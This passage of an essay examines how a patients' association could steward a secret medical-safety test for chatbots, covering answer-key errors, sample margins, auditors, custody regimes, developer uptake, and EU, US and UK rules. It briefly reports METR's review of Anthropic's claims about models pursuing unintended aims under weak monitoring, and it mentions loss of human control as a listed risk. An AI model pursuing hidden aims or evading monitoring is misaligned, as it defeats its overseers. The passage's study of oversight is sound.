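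The patients' association could file a record like this for every run without revealing any test cases. It could add the instructions it gave the chatbot, the limit on reply length, the name of the grading model and the number of cases about each danger. A second tester could then tell whether two scores are comparable, and the association or its server could repeat the run with the same settings. But the second tester could not run the cases independently.

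The association could publish its marking policy too. *Improving Digital Safety Evaluation Datasets*, a project that is auditing widely used safety datasets, criticises many of them for not explaining how people labelled the content or where it came from. The project plans to release a new dataset together with the policies behind it, but a steward could release the policy and hold back the data. For example, the policy might fail any reply that recommends a drug that is dangerous with a condition the patient has mentioned, unless the reply gives a clear warning. A kidney specialist could object to that rule without seeing the cases, perhaps because it passes replies that leave the warning until the last line.

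Published records and policies are less useful for understanding a surprising score. UK AISI's *Transect* (2026) explains that the final score of a long test reveals little about what an AI agent tried, where it got stuck or how the test's set-up affected it. To help with this, AISI released a tool in October 2026 that turns the full transcript into a report, which reviewers can check against the original passages. Because a transcript contains the test questions, the owner of a closed test can offer this check only to people it trusts.

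Governments are trying to settle what evaluators should disclose. The international network of AI institutes, whose members include Kenya, Japan and the United States, completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a related series of posts, Canada's ISED asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly. The association could meet much of that standard by publishing records, but trust would be harder to establish because readers would have to assume that the answers are right.

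### Errors in a hidden answer key

Experts make mistakes in reference answers, even in their own fields. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists supplied 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. The best AI agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. Several answers that the graders first marked wrong turned out to be correct, because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

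The team could discover this because it had both the solutions and the models' replies. An automated check after the final runs also found two problems that left a convention unspecified, so more than one answer was defensible. The grading key now allows for the conventions the models chose. Chandra and colleagues have published the problems and warn that other ambiguities may remain. If they had published only the scores, an outside physicist could not have told a model's mistake from a mistake in the key. With 50 problems, each wrong reference answer can lower a good model's score by 2 percentage points.

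Such errors are common enough to change what a benchmark appears to show. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 63 percent of the audited cases to flaws in the benchmarks. In many cases, the model's solution was correct and the reference solution was wrong.

Errors in an answer key distort the scores of the best models most. Suppose 20 of the association's 400 rubrics are out of date. A chatbot that gave perfect advice would score 95 percent, while one that repeated the outdated advice would get credit for it on those 20 cases. Faulty questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, hid a large difference between two models. Cruz and Aji report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original set, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on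 the version researchers had corrected.

Publishing a test lets outsiders look for errors, but somebody still has to do the work. GSM8K's questions and answers had been public since 2021, but the cleaned version didn't come out until 2025. Errors can also be found without publication. Epoch AI found errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems through its own AI-assisted review, while almost all of the problems were secret.

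A steward can use the same approach by listing the cases in which several strong models agree with one another but disagree with the rubric, and asking a doctor to read those first. The doctor should decide from the medical evidence and ignore how many models agreed, because the models may all share the mistake that the test is meant to catch. The doctor should also read some cases that the models passed, because a rubric that accepts dangerous advice may produce no disagreement that would put the case on the list.

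### How precise is a small set of cases?

Secrecy also makes scores less precise, because an owner who wants to keep cases unseen can use only a few at a time. If a chatbot's true pass rate is *p* and the test has *n* cases, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With a true rate of 60 percent and 400 cases, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 0.0245. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4.8 percentage points. If the association repeated the test many times with new cases of the same kind, about 95 in every 100 scores would fall between 55.2 and 64.8 percent.

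The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a test with a quarter as many cases has twice the margin. The last column below is calculated for two chatbots that each have a true rate of 60 percent and are tested on separate sets of cases.

| Cases per chatbot | Margin on one score | Margin on the difference between two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.8 points | 6.8 points |
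| 100 | 9.6 points | 13.6 points |
| 50 | 13.6 points | 19.2 points |

In the dispute with the company, 20 failures in 50 cases would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 26 to 54 percent. The association could not reliably use a sample that small to test a claim that the next version's pass rate has risen from 60 to 70 percent, because the margin of error on that 10-point change would be nearly 19 points. Running both versions on the same 50 cases would usually narrow the margin, because a case that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other, but the developer would already have those cases from the first round.

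If 40 of the 400 cases concern kidney disease, a random draw of 50 will include only about five of them, too few for kidney patients to learn much from.

A leak can distort a single score less than using a small test set does. In the earlier example, the leak of 80 cases raised a chatbot's result by 7 points, about half the margin of error for a clean set of 50. But the association can calculate the margin of error, print it beside the score and reduce it by testing again. It usually can't tell how much a leak has changed a score, and the effect always favours developers whose models have seen the cases. A small clean set is therefore better for checking a company's claims, though a large, slightly leaked one might still be better for finding out which dangers are common.

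These margins account only for chance. They don't include errors from wrong rubrics, which would affect a test of 400 cases as much as one of 50. They are also valid only if the cases are a fair sample of what patients ask, which isn't guaranteed when twenty volunteers write them from their own experience.

### Letting an auditor in

A steward can let a few people read what the public can't. AI developers have begun to do this with evidence about their own models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks its models pose and kept a fuller version private. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, read the private version. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing unintended aims was low.

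They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

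The public still hasn't seen those examples and can't judge whether METR read them correctly. The review adds a statement from a named outsider that the hidden evidence exists and counts against the company. A journalist could publish that statement, but it provides less than an open test would.

The review had limits that would matter in any similar arrangement. METR worked only from Anthropic's own report and did no testing for the review. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments, but a veto could have kept a harsher review from readers.

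METR had better terms for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR also had extensive internal data beyond the report. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

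Like Anthropic, the patients' association would own the secret material, and it could adopt the November terms. An auditor would read the cases, replies and run log on the association's computer and take no copies. The association could remove any passage of the auditor's report that revealed a case, but it could not remove conclusions, and the auditor could tell readers what kind of material had been removed.

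Such an audit need not take long. If a third of the rubrics were wrong, as in FrontierMath, an auditor who read ten cases chosen at random would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one wrong rubric. If only 20 of the 400 were wrong, the auditor would have about a 40 percent chance with ten cases and about an 80 percent chance with thirty. At ten minutes each, thirty cases would take five hours.

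### Who vets the auditors?

Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company lists what it looks for, including expertise in testing advanced models and independence, which rules out owning Anthropic shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

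Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

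Gyges wrote in September, before either review came out. In both reviews, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on points that mattered, which is some evidence that the ties have not silenced it. The reviews do not resolve the objection about authority, because Anthropic granted the access and could end it.

Funding raises the same problem, because Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators within the AI company. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

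One response is to give the auditor a narrower job. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute and report on publicly. This makes it harder for a friendly auditor to write a vague endorsement. The patients' association could submit claims such as these:

- Two doctors approved every rubric, and neither works for an AI company.
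- No developer has received any of the cases outside a recorded test.
- The association has published the result of every test it ran.

An auditor could settle the first and third largely from records. The second is harder because a volunteer might have pasted a case into a chatbot and forgotten about it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditing because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor's verdict would therefore rest on private judgement, and Cotra would rather have companies publish the evidence. This objection applies less to the claims in the list, which can be checked without new science, than to the question of whether the rubrics are right. Jafari and colleagues found that three psychiatrists who used the same rubric barely agreed on AI replies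 about mental health, so readers would learn little from one psychiatrist's approval of a secret test. The auditor would have to publish the reasoning with the verdict, or the association would need several auditors who were free to disagree in public.

An organisation like METR could check the run log and the statistics, but it would have no special insight into how a worried patient writes, so the association could ask members of another patients' group to check that part. The association should not choose every auditor itself, for the same reason that people are uneasy about Anthropic's arrangement, and neither should the developer. Instead, a medical charity or public body could draw up a list of auditors, and the association and the developer could each strike names from it. The fee could come from a fund that several associations and developers pay into. Companies would still have some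 influence over the fund, but no single company could end an audit by withdrawing its money.

### Five ways to hold the 400 cases

The table grades five regimes as good, fair or poor. The grades assume that the association owns the cases in the first four regimes, and that in the fourth a steward holds them for the association and admits auditors under the terms described above. The "Leakage" grade is for protection against leakage, so "good" means strong protection.

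| Regime | Repeating the score | Checking validity | Audit | Leakage | Community control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | **Good:** anyone can run the cases | **Good:** any doctor or patient can read them | **Fair:** the cases are open, but contracts and training data may not be | **Poor:** crawlers can collect the file | **Poor:** the association can't recall copies |
| Gated licence | **Good:** approved users can run the cases | **Fair:** approved users can read them but not quote them publicly | **Fair:** the association could refuse a critic | **Fair:** crawlers stay out, but every user has a copy | **Fair:** the association sets terms it may be unable to enforce |
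| Hidden server | **Fair:** outsiders can request a run but must trust the server | **Poor:** no outsider reads the rubrics | **Poor:** nobody checks the operator | **Fair:** closed models' providers receive the questions | **Good:** the association can refuse or stop any run |
| Steward with auditor access | **Fair:** only auditors can repeat it independently | **Fair:** a few people read everything | **Good:** auditors see the cases, logs and contracts | **Fair:** as for the server, plus a few readers | **Good:** if the steward's terms bind it to the members |
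| Developer ownership | **Poor:** outsiders need the developer's permission | **Poor:** the developer chooses who reads the cases | **Poor:** the developer can refuse | **Poor:** the company under test has the answers | **Poor:** the members have only what the contract gives them |

Some of these grades depend on details. If a developer publishes a test it owns, as OpenAI did with HealthBench, the first three grades in the bottom row rise to match those for open release. The hidden server's grade for leakage would rise from fair to good if the association tested only open models on its own computer. The steward's grade for audit would fall from good to poor if the developer chose the auditors.

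Adding up the grades would be a mistake, because people give the five columns different weights. A university comparing models may care most about repeating scores and choose the gated licence. The association mainly needs patients, doctors and journalists to believe its warnings, and it also wants to be able to check the next version of the chatbot. For that, the steward with auditor access looks strongest, though its validity grade is lower than open release's.

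The association can improve that grade by publishing the 50 cases it drew after each round, with their rubrics and the chatbot's replies. It has already sent those cases to a developer, so publishing them gives up little secrecy, although developers will learn something about the style of the remaining cases. The company in the dispute could then contest each of the 20 failures in public, and the journalist could ask a doctor to read them.

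The association drew the 50 cases at random, so they also provide evidence about the cases that are still secret. If outside doctors found nothing wrong with the 50, readers could be fairly confident that no more than about 6 percent of the whole set was faulty. If the doctors found three bad rubrics, the association should expect about 20 more among the remaining 350 and look for them before the next round.

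## Will developers use a test they do not control?

Even if outside doctors confirmed that all 20 failures in the association's sample were dangerous, the company could still release its next chatbot unchanged. Owning the cases lets the association decide who sees them, but it does not oblige a developer to run them or act on the result.

### Do developers use outside tests?

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry. Participants often did not know whether anyone used the tests they had published. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but did not know whether any developer had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive. Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark.

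The industry participants based their own safety decisions on internal evaluations rather than published benchmarks. These evaluations drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and outsiders seldom see them. One participant pointed out that a bad score on a public safety benchmark has no clear consequences for the company.

Five interviews can show that this happens, but not how often. The researchers recruited mainly through their professional networks and social media, so the sample was not random. Even if it had been random and all five had given the same answer, the true share among all benchmark builders could be as low as about half.

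Larger studies cover what developers publish, which is easier to count than what they use. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builners* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records all 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Developers had wholly or partly created only 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, so they are willing to use tests that others wrote. But none of the 231 tested for bias, safety problems or potential harms. Some newer benchmarks concerned health, but Baack and colleagues classify these as tests of whether a model matches people's preferences.

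The study left out model cards, where developers usually report safety results, so it shows only what companies advertise. A developer may run many safety tests that it never mentions in an announcement.

Developers also decide what to say a score measures. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of programming, but only 54 percent of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others placed it under reasoning or the work of AI agents, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A company could likewise present a good score on the patients' 400 cases as proof of medical knowledge, when the cases test whether a chatbot warns people about danger.

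Published criticism did not stop developers from using a popular test. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed literature contradicted about 29 percent of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Baack and colleagues found that over 60 percent of the year's mentions of the test came after that report. Many of those mentions would have come late in the year anyway, because the test was released in January. Still, a community that finds errors in a benchmark that developers use cannot count on them to drop it.

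Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, did include model cards. They scored 186 developers' release reports and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on how fully they reported seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy and unequal performance. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison somewhat favors the outside evaluations, because the researchers searched for papers and leaderboards on these subjects. The scores measure how detailed the reporting was, not how good the tests were or whether any developer acted on them.

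Ten interviews with developers help to explain the difference. One developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same developer said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Several interviewees said that offensive or otherwise sensitive content got more attention because it threatens a company's reputation. By that logic, a developer would be more likely to run the ibuprofen cases if a hospital asked for the score or a newspaper printed the replies.

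### Who holds power in evaluation?

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that this state of affairs is unjust as well as inconvenient. They use the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described oppression as something that ordinary institutions can produce without a tyrant. Their argument has five steps:

1. Benchmarks steer AI development. Developers adjust their models to raise scores, and buyers, journalists and regulators treat the scores as evidence of quality.
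2. A few well-funded institutions create the most influential benchmarks, and their outlook shapes what counts as a right answer. Several of the 20 question-answering datasets in an earlier study by Kraft and colleagues over-represented men or Western places.
3. Everyone else works on terms they did not set, which harms them in four of the ways that Young identified. Researchers improve scores that richer companies turn into products (exploitation). People who work on less-supported languages find their results overlooked (marginalisation). Users and most researchers cannot contest the measure (powerlessness), and one culture's standard passes for a neutral one (cultural imperialism).
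4. Nobody has to intend these harms, because they can follow from many individually defensible choices.
5. The most powerful companies could change the system, and they benefit from leaving it alone. The injustice is therefore avoidable, and those companies bear more of the responsibility for ending it.

Anyone may publish a benchmark, but Branford and Kraft argue that few benchmarks become shared standards, and that only rich companies can turn most of the improvements that come from them into widely used products. They are also wary of simply inviting more communities to contribute, because a developer might use the new data to enter another market and still ignore the community's view of what a good model is.

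The best reply is that open benchmarks also help those with little power. A small laboratory with no reputation can run a public test to show that its model matches a famous one. Without such tests, buyers would probably rely even more on brand names. A patients' group can also use a public test score to embarrass a large company. This reply weakens the third step but not the fifth, since a system can help some outsiders and still favour the companies that dominate it.

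The first step also applies poorly to safety tests. If the five interviewees are typical, published safety benchmarks have very little influence, and whoever chooses which tests to run and announce holds the power. Of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues recorded, 63 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements, which suggests that developers have plenty to choose from. This supports Branford and Kraft's conclusion about who holds power, but it also means that a community gains less from owning a benchmark than they imply. They want regulators to provide places where people can contest how AI is evaluated, with local tests repeated over time, which would give a community somewhere to take its result.

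### Publishing the scores

In one well-documented case that predates today's chatbots, a published test changed commercial products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist whose own face some software had failed to detect, and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*. It found that commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph made by far the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year. IBM, Microsoft and Face++, the companies named in the first study, had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31 and 22.5 percent of those women, respectively.

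The difference suggests that being named mattered, although the companies may have differed in other ways. The second study reused the first study's photographs, so the new scores may overstate how much the systems improved on other faces.

Dai argues for public feedback on the grounds that evaluations can influence consequential decisions. *Gender Shades* supports this for a product with one simple task and an embarrassing error rate. It is harder to say how often this holds for chatbots. Neither *Between Rigor and Reality* nor the two larger studies followed a community's test from publication to a change in a model, so they can't settle the question.

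Publishing scores also works only if people who matter to the developer read them. In *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Schwartz and colleagues (2025) found that people who work in journalism seldom use existing benchmarks to choose a model for a task. They were interested in more rigorous tests that fitted their work. Interviewees in *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of people who use benchmarks or decide not to, also described problems with existing benchmarks. The researchers coded 76 passages about such problems and only 14 about areas that already had enough benchmarks. The association might therefore do better to publish ten of the chatbot's worst replies alongside its score, because a pharmacist can see at once what is wrong with them.

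### Withholding the data

A developer might accept conditions in exchange for the 400 cases, such as publishing its score or reporting which faults it has fixed. The association's bargaining power depends on what it would cost the developer to do without the cases. At two hours a case and $150 an hour for doctors, 400 replacements would cost $120,000, which is very little for a company that trains advanced models. The developer could also have the replacements within weeks, and it would own them.

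Communities whose knowledge is scarce should be in a stronger position, but developers can still manage without them. Te Hiku Media declined to sell its Māori recordings to an American company. OpenAI nevertheless trained Whisper, a speech recognition system released in 2022, on more than a thousand hours of internet audio that it had labelled as Māori. Withholding the recordings protected that collection but gave Te Hiku Media no say over Whisper.

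One advantage of a held-out test over training data is that a developer can write its own cases but can't produce a score that people will accept as independent. If hospitals or insurers asked for that score, the developer would need the association's cooperation. Withholding the test is therefore likely to work best when a buyer is also pressing for a score.

### Conditions set by public buyers

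A public buyer can refuse to sign a contract until a product passes a test. A US law known as Section 508 already requires federal agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use. The US Access Board writes the standards, and most of its public members must have disabilities. Unlike the patients' association, this affected community has a formal role in writing requirements that suppliers cannot easily ignore.

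Britain's National Health Service (NHS) also assesses digital health products before buying them, including for clinical safety. The association could ask the NHS to add the 400 cases to that assessment, with a steward running the test. This condition would directly cover only the products the NHS buys. The many patients who ask free chatbots for advice at home would benefit only if the developer corrected the underlying model for everyone.

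Buyers can also push developers in a direction a community dislikes. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A group testing for racial bias might find that the US government, the largest customer in the market, regards its test as political. A community that wants buyers to require its test still has to persuade them.

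### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules on outside testing. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

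The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. A developer can skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The code gives a public call that stays open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

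The patients' test would probably fall outside this duty. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Signatories must also look for other risks, including those to public health. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a much weaker chatbot could give the same bad advice about ibuprofen.

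The code mentions affected communities but does not give them a right to take part. It lists community consultations as one way to gather information about risks, and it includes "community-driven model evaluations" and regular dialogue with affected people among its examples of how to monitor a model after release. Signatories have to take these examples into account but can choose other methods. Outside evaluators need technical experience and secure systems as well as knowledge of the subject, so most community groups would need a partner.

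According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A community can send the Commission evidence, but the Commission decides whether to act on it.

American rules have so far concentrated on catastrophic risk too. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but does not require them to use any. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part. As introduced, the bill does not give affected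 communities a role in designing the tests.

In July 2024 the British government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not passed a law imposing them. AISI tests advanced models by agreement with the companies and focuses on serious security risks. In all three places, the law gives the least support to the people most likely to test for everyday medical harm.

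### Getting access to the model

Testers can't publish a score for a model they can't access. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and an automated system may suspend an account that sends many alarming messages. A volunteer who submits 50 test cases about overdoses could look much like someone planning to misuse the chatbot.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test AI systems in good faith, and more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support. Developers would promise not to sue testers who follow a published policy on disclosing faults. They would also promise not to close those testers' accounts, and could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to academic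 research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear. Reuel and colleagues also recommend safe harbours, but to protect developers that honestly report their own models' faults.

Copyright law has not solved the access problem. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office advised against exempting AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the difficulties researchers described came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

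The EU code contains the most widely adopted protection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter's provisions on testing after release would help a community group that a developer had accepted as an evaluator.

| Promise to outside evaluators | Limit |
|---|---|
| Free access to the most capable version on the market | The developer publishes the selection criteria and chooses the evaluators |
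| Access to a version with the fewest safeguards | The developer may admit fewer people and demand more security |
| No training on the test's inputs or outputs without permission | The evaluator can't easily check |
| No legal or technical retaliation for testing or publishing | The evaluator must meet conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service |
| No delay to publication of more than 30 business days | The developer may ask for longer in exceptional cases |

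The third promise is close to the evaluation-only term that the association wants, and it comes from the developers' side without negotiation. When signatories arrange the tests required before release, the code goes further and forbids them to store or analyse the inputs and outputs without the evaluator's permission.

Evaluators lose the rule's protection against retaliation if they use their findings to threaten a developer, but disclosure under a policy and timetable agreed in advance does not count as a threat. The association might therefore lose the protection if it threatened to go to the newspapers unless a company fixed its chatbot by Friday, but would keep it if it had agreed beforehand to publish every result after six weeks.

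These promises cover tests for systemic risk by evaluators the developer has accepted. A lone researcher or a patients' association with an ordinary subscription probably can't rely on them. The association could ask a university that already has access to run the 400 cases. The university would need the developer's agreement to use that access to test everyday medical advice, unless it could show that the danger was systemic.
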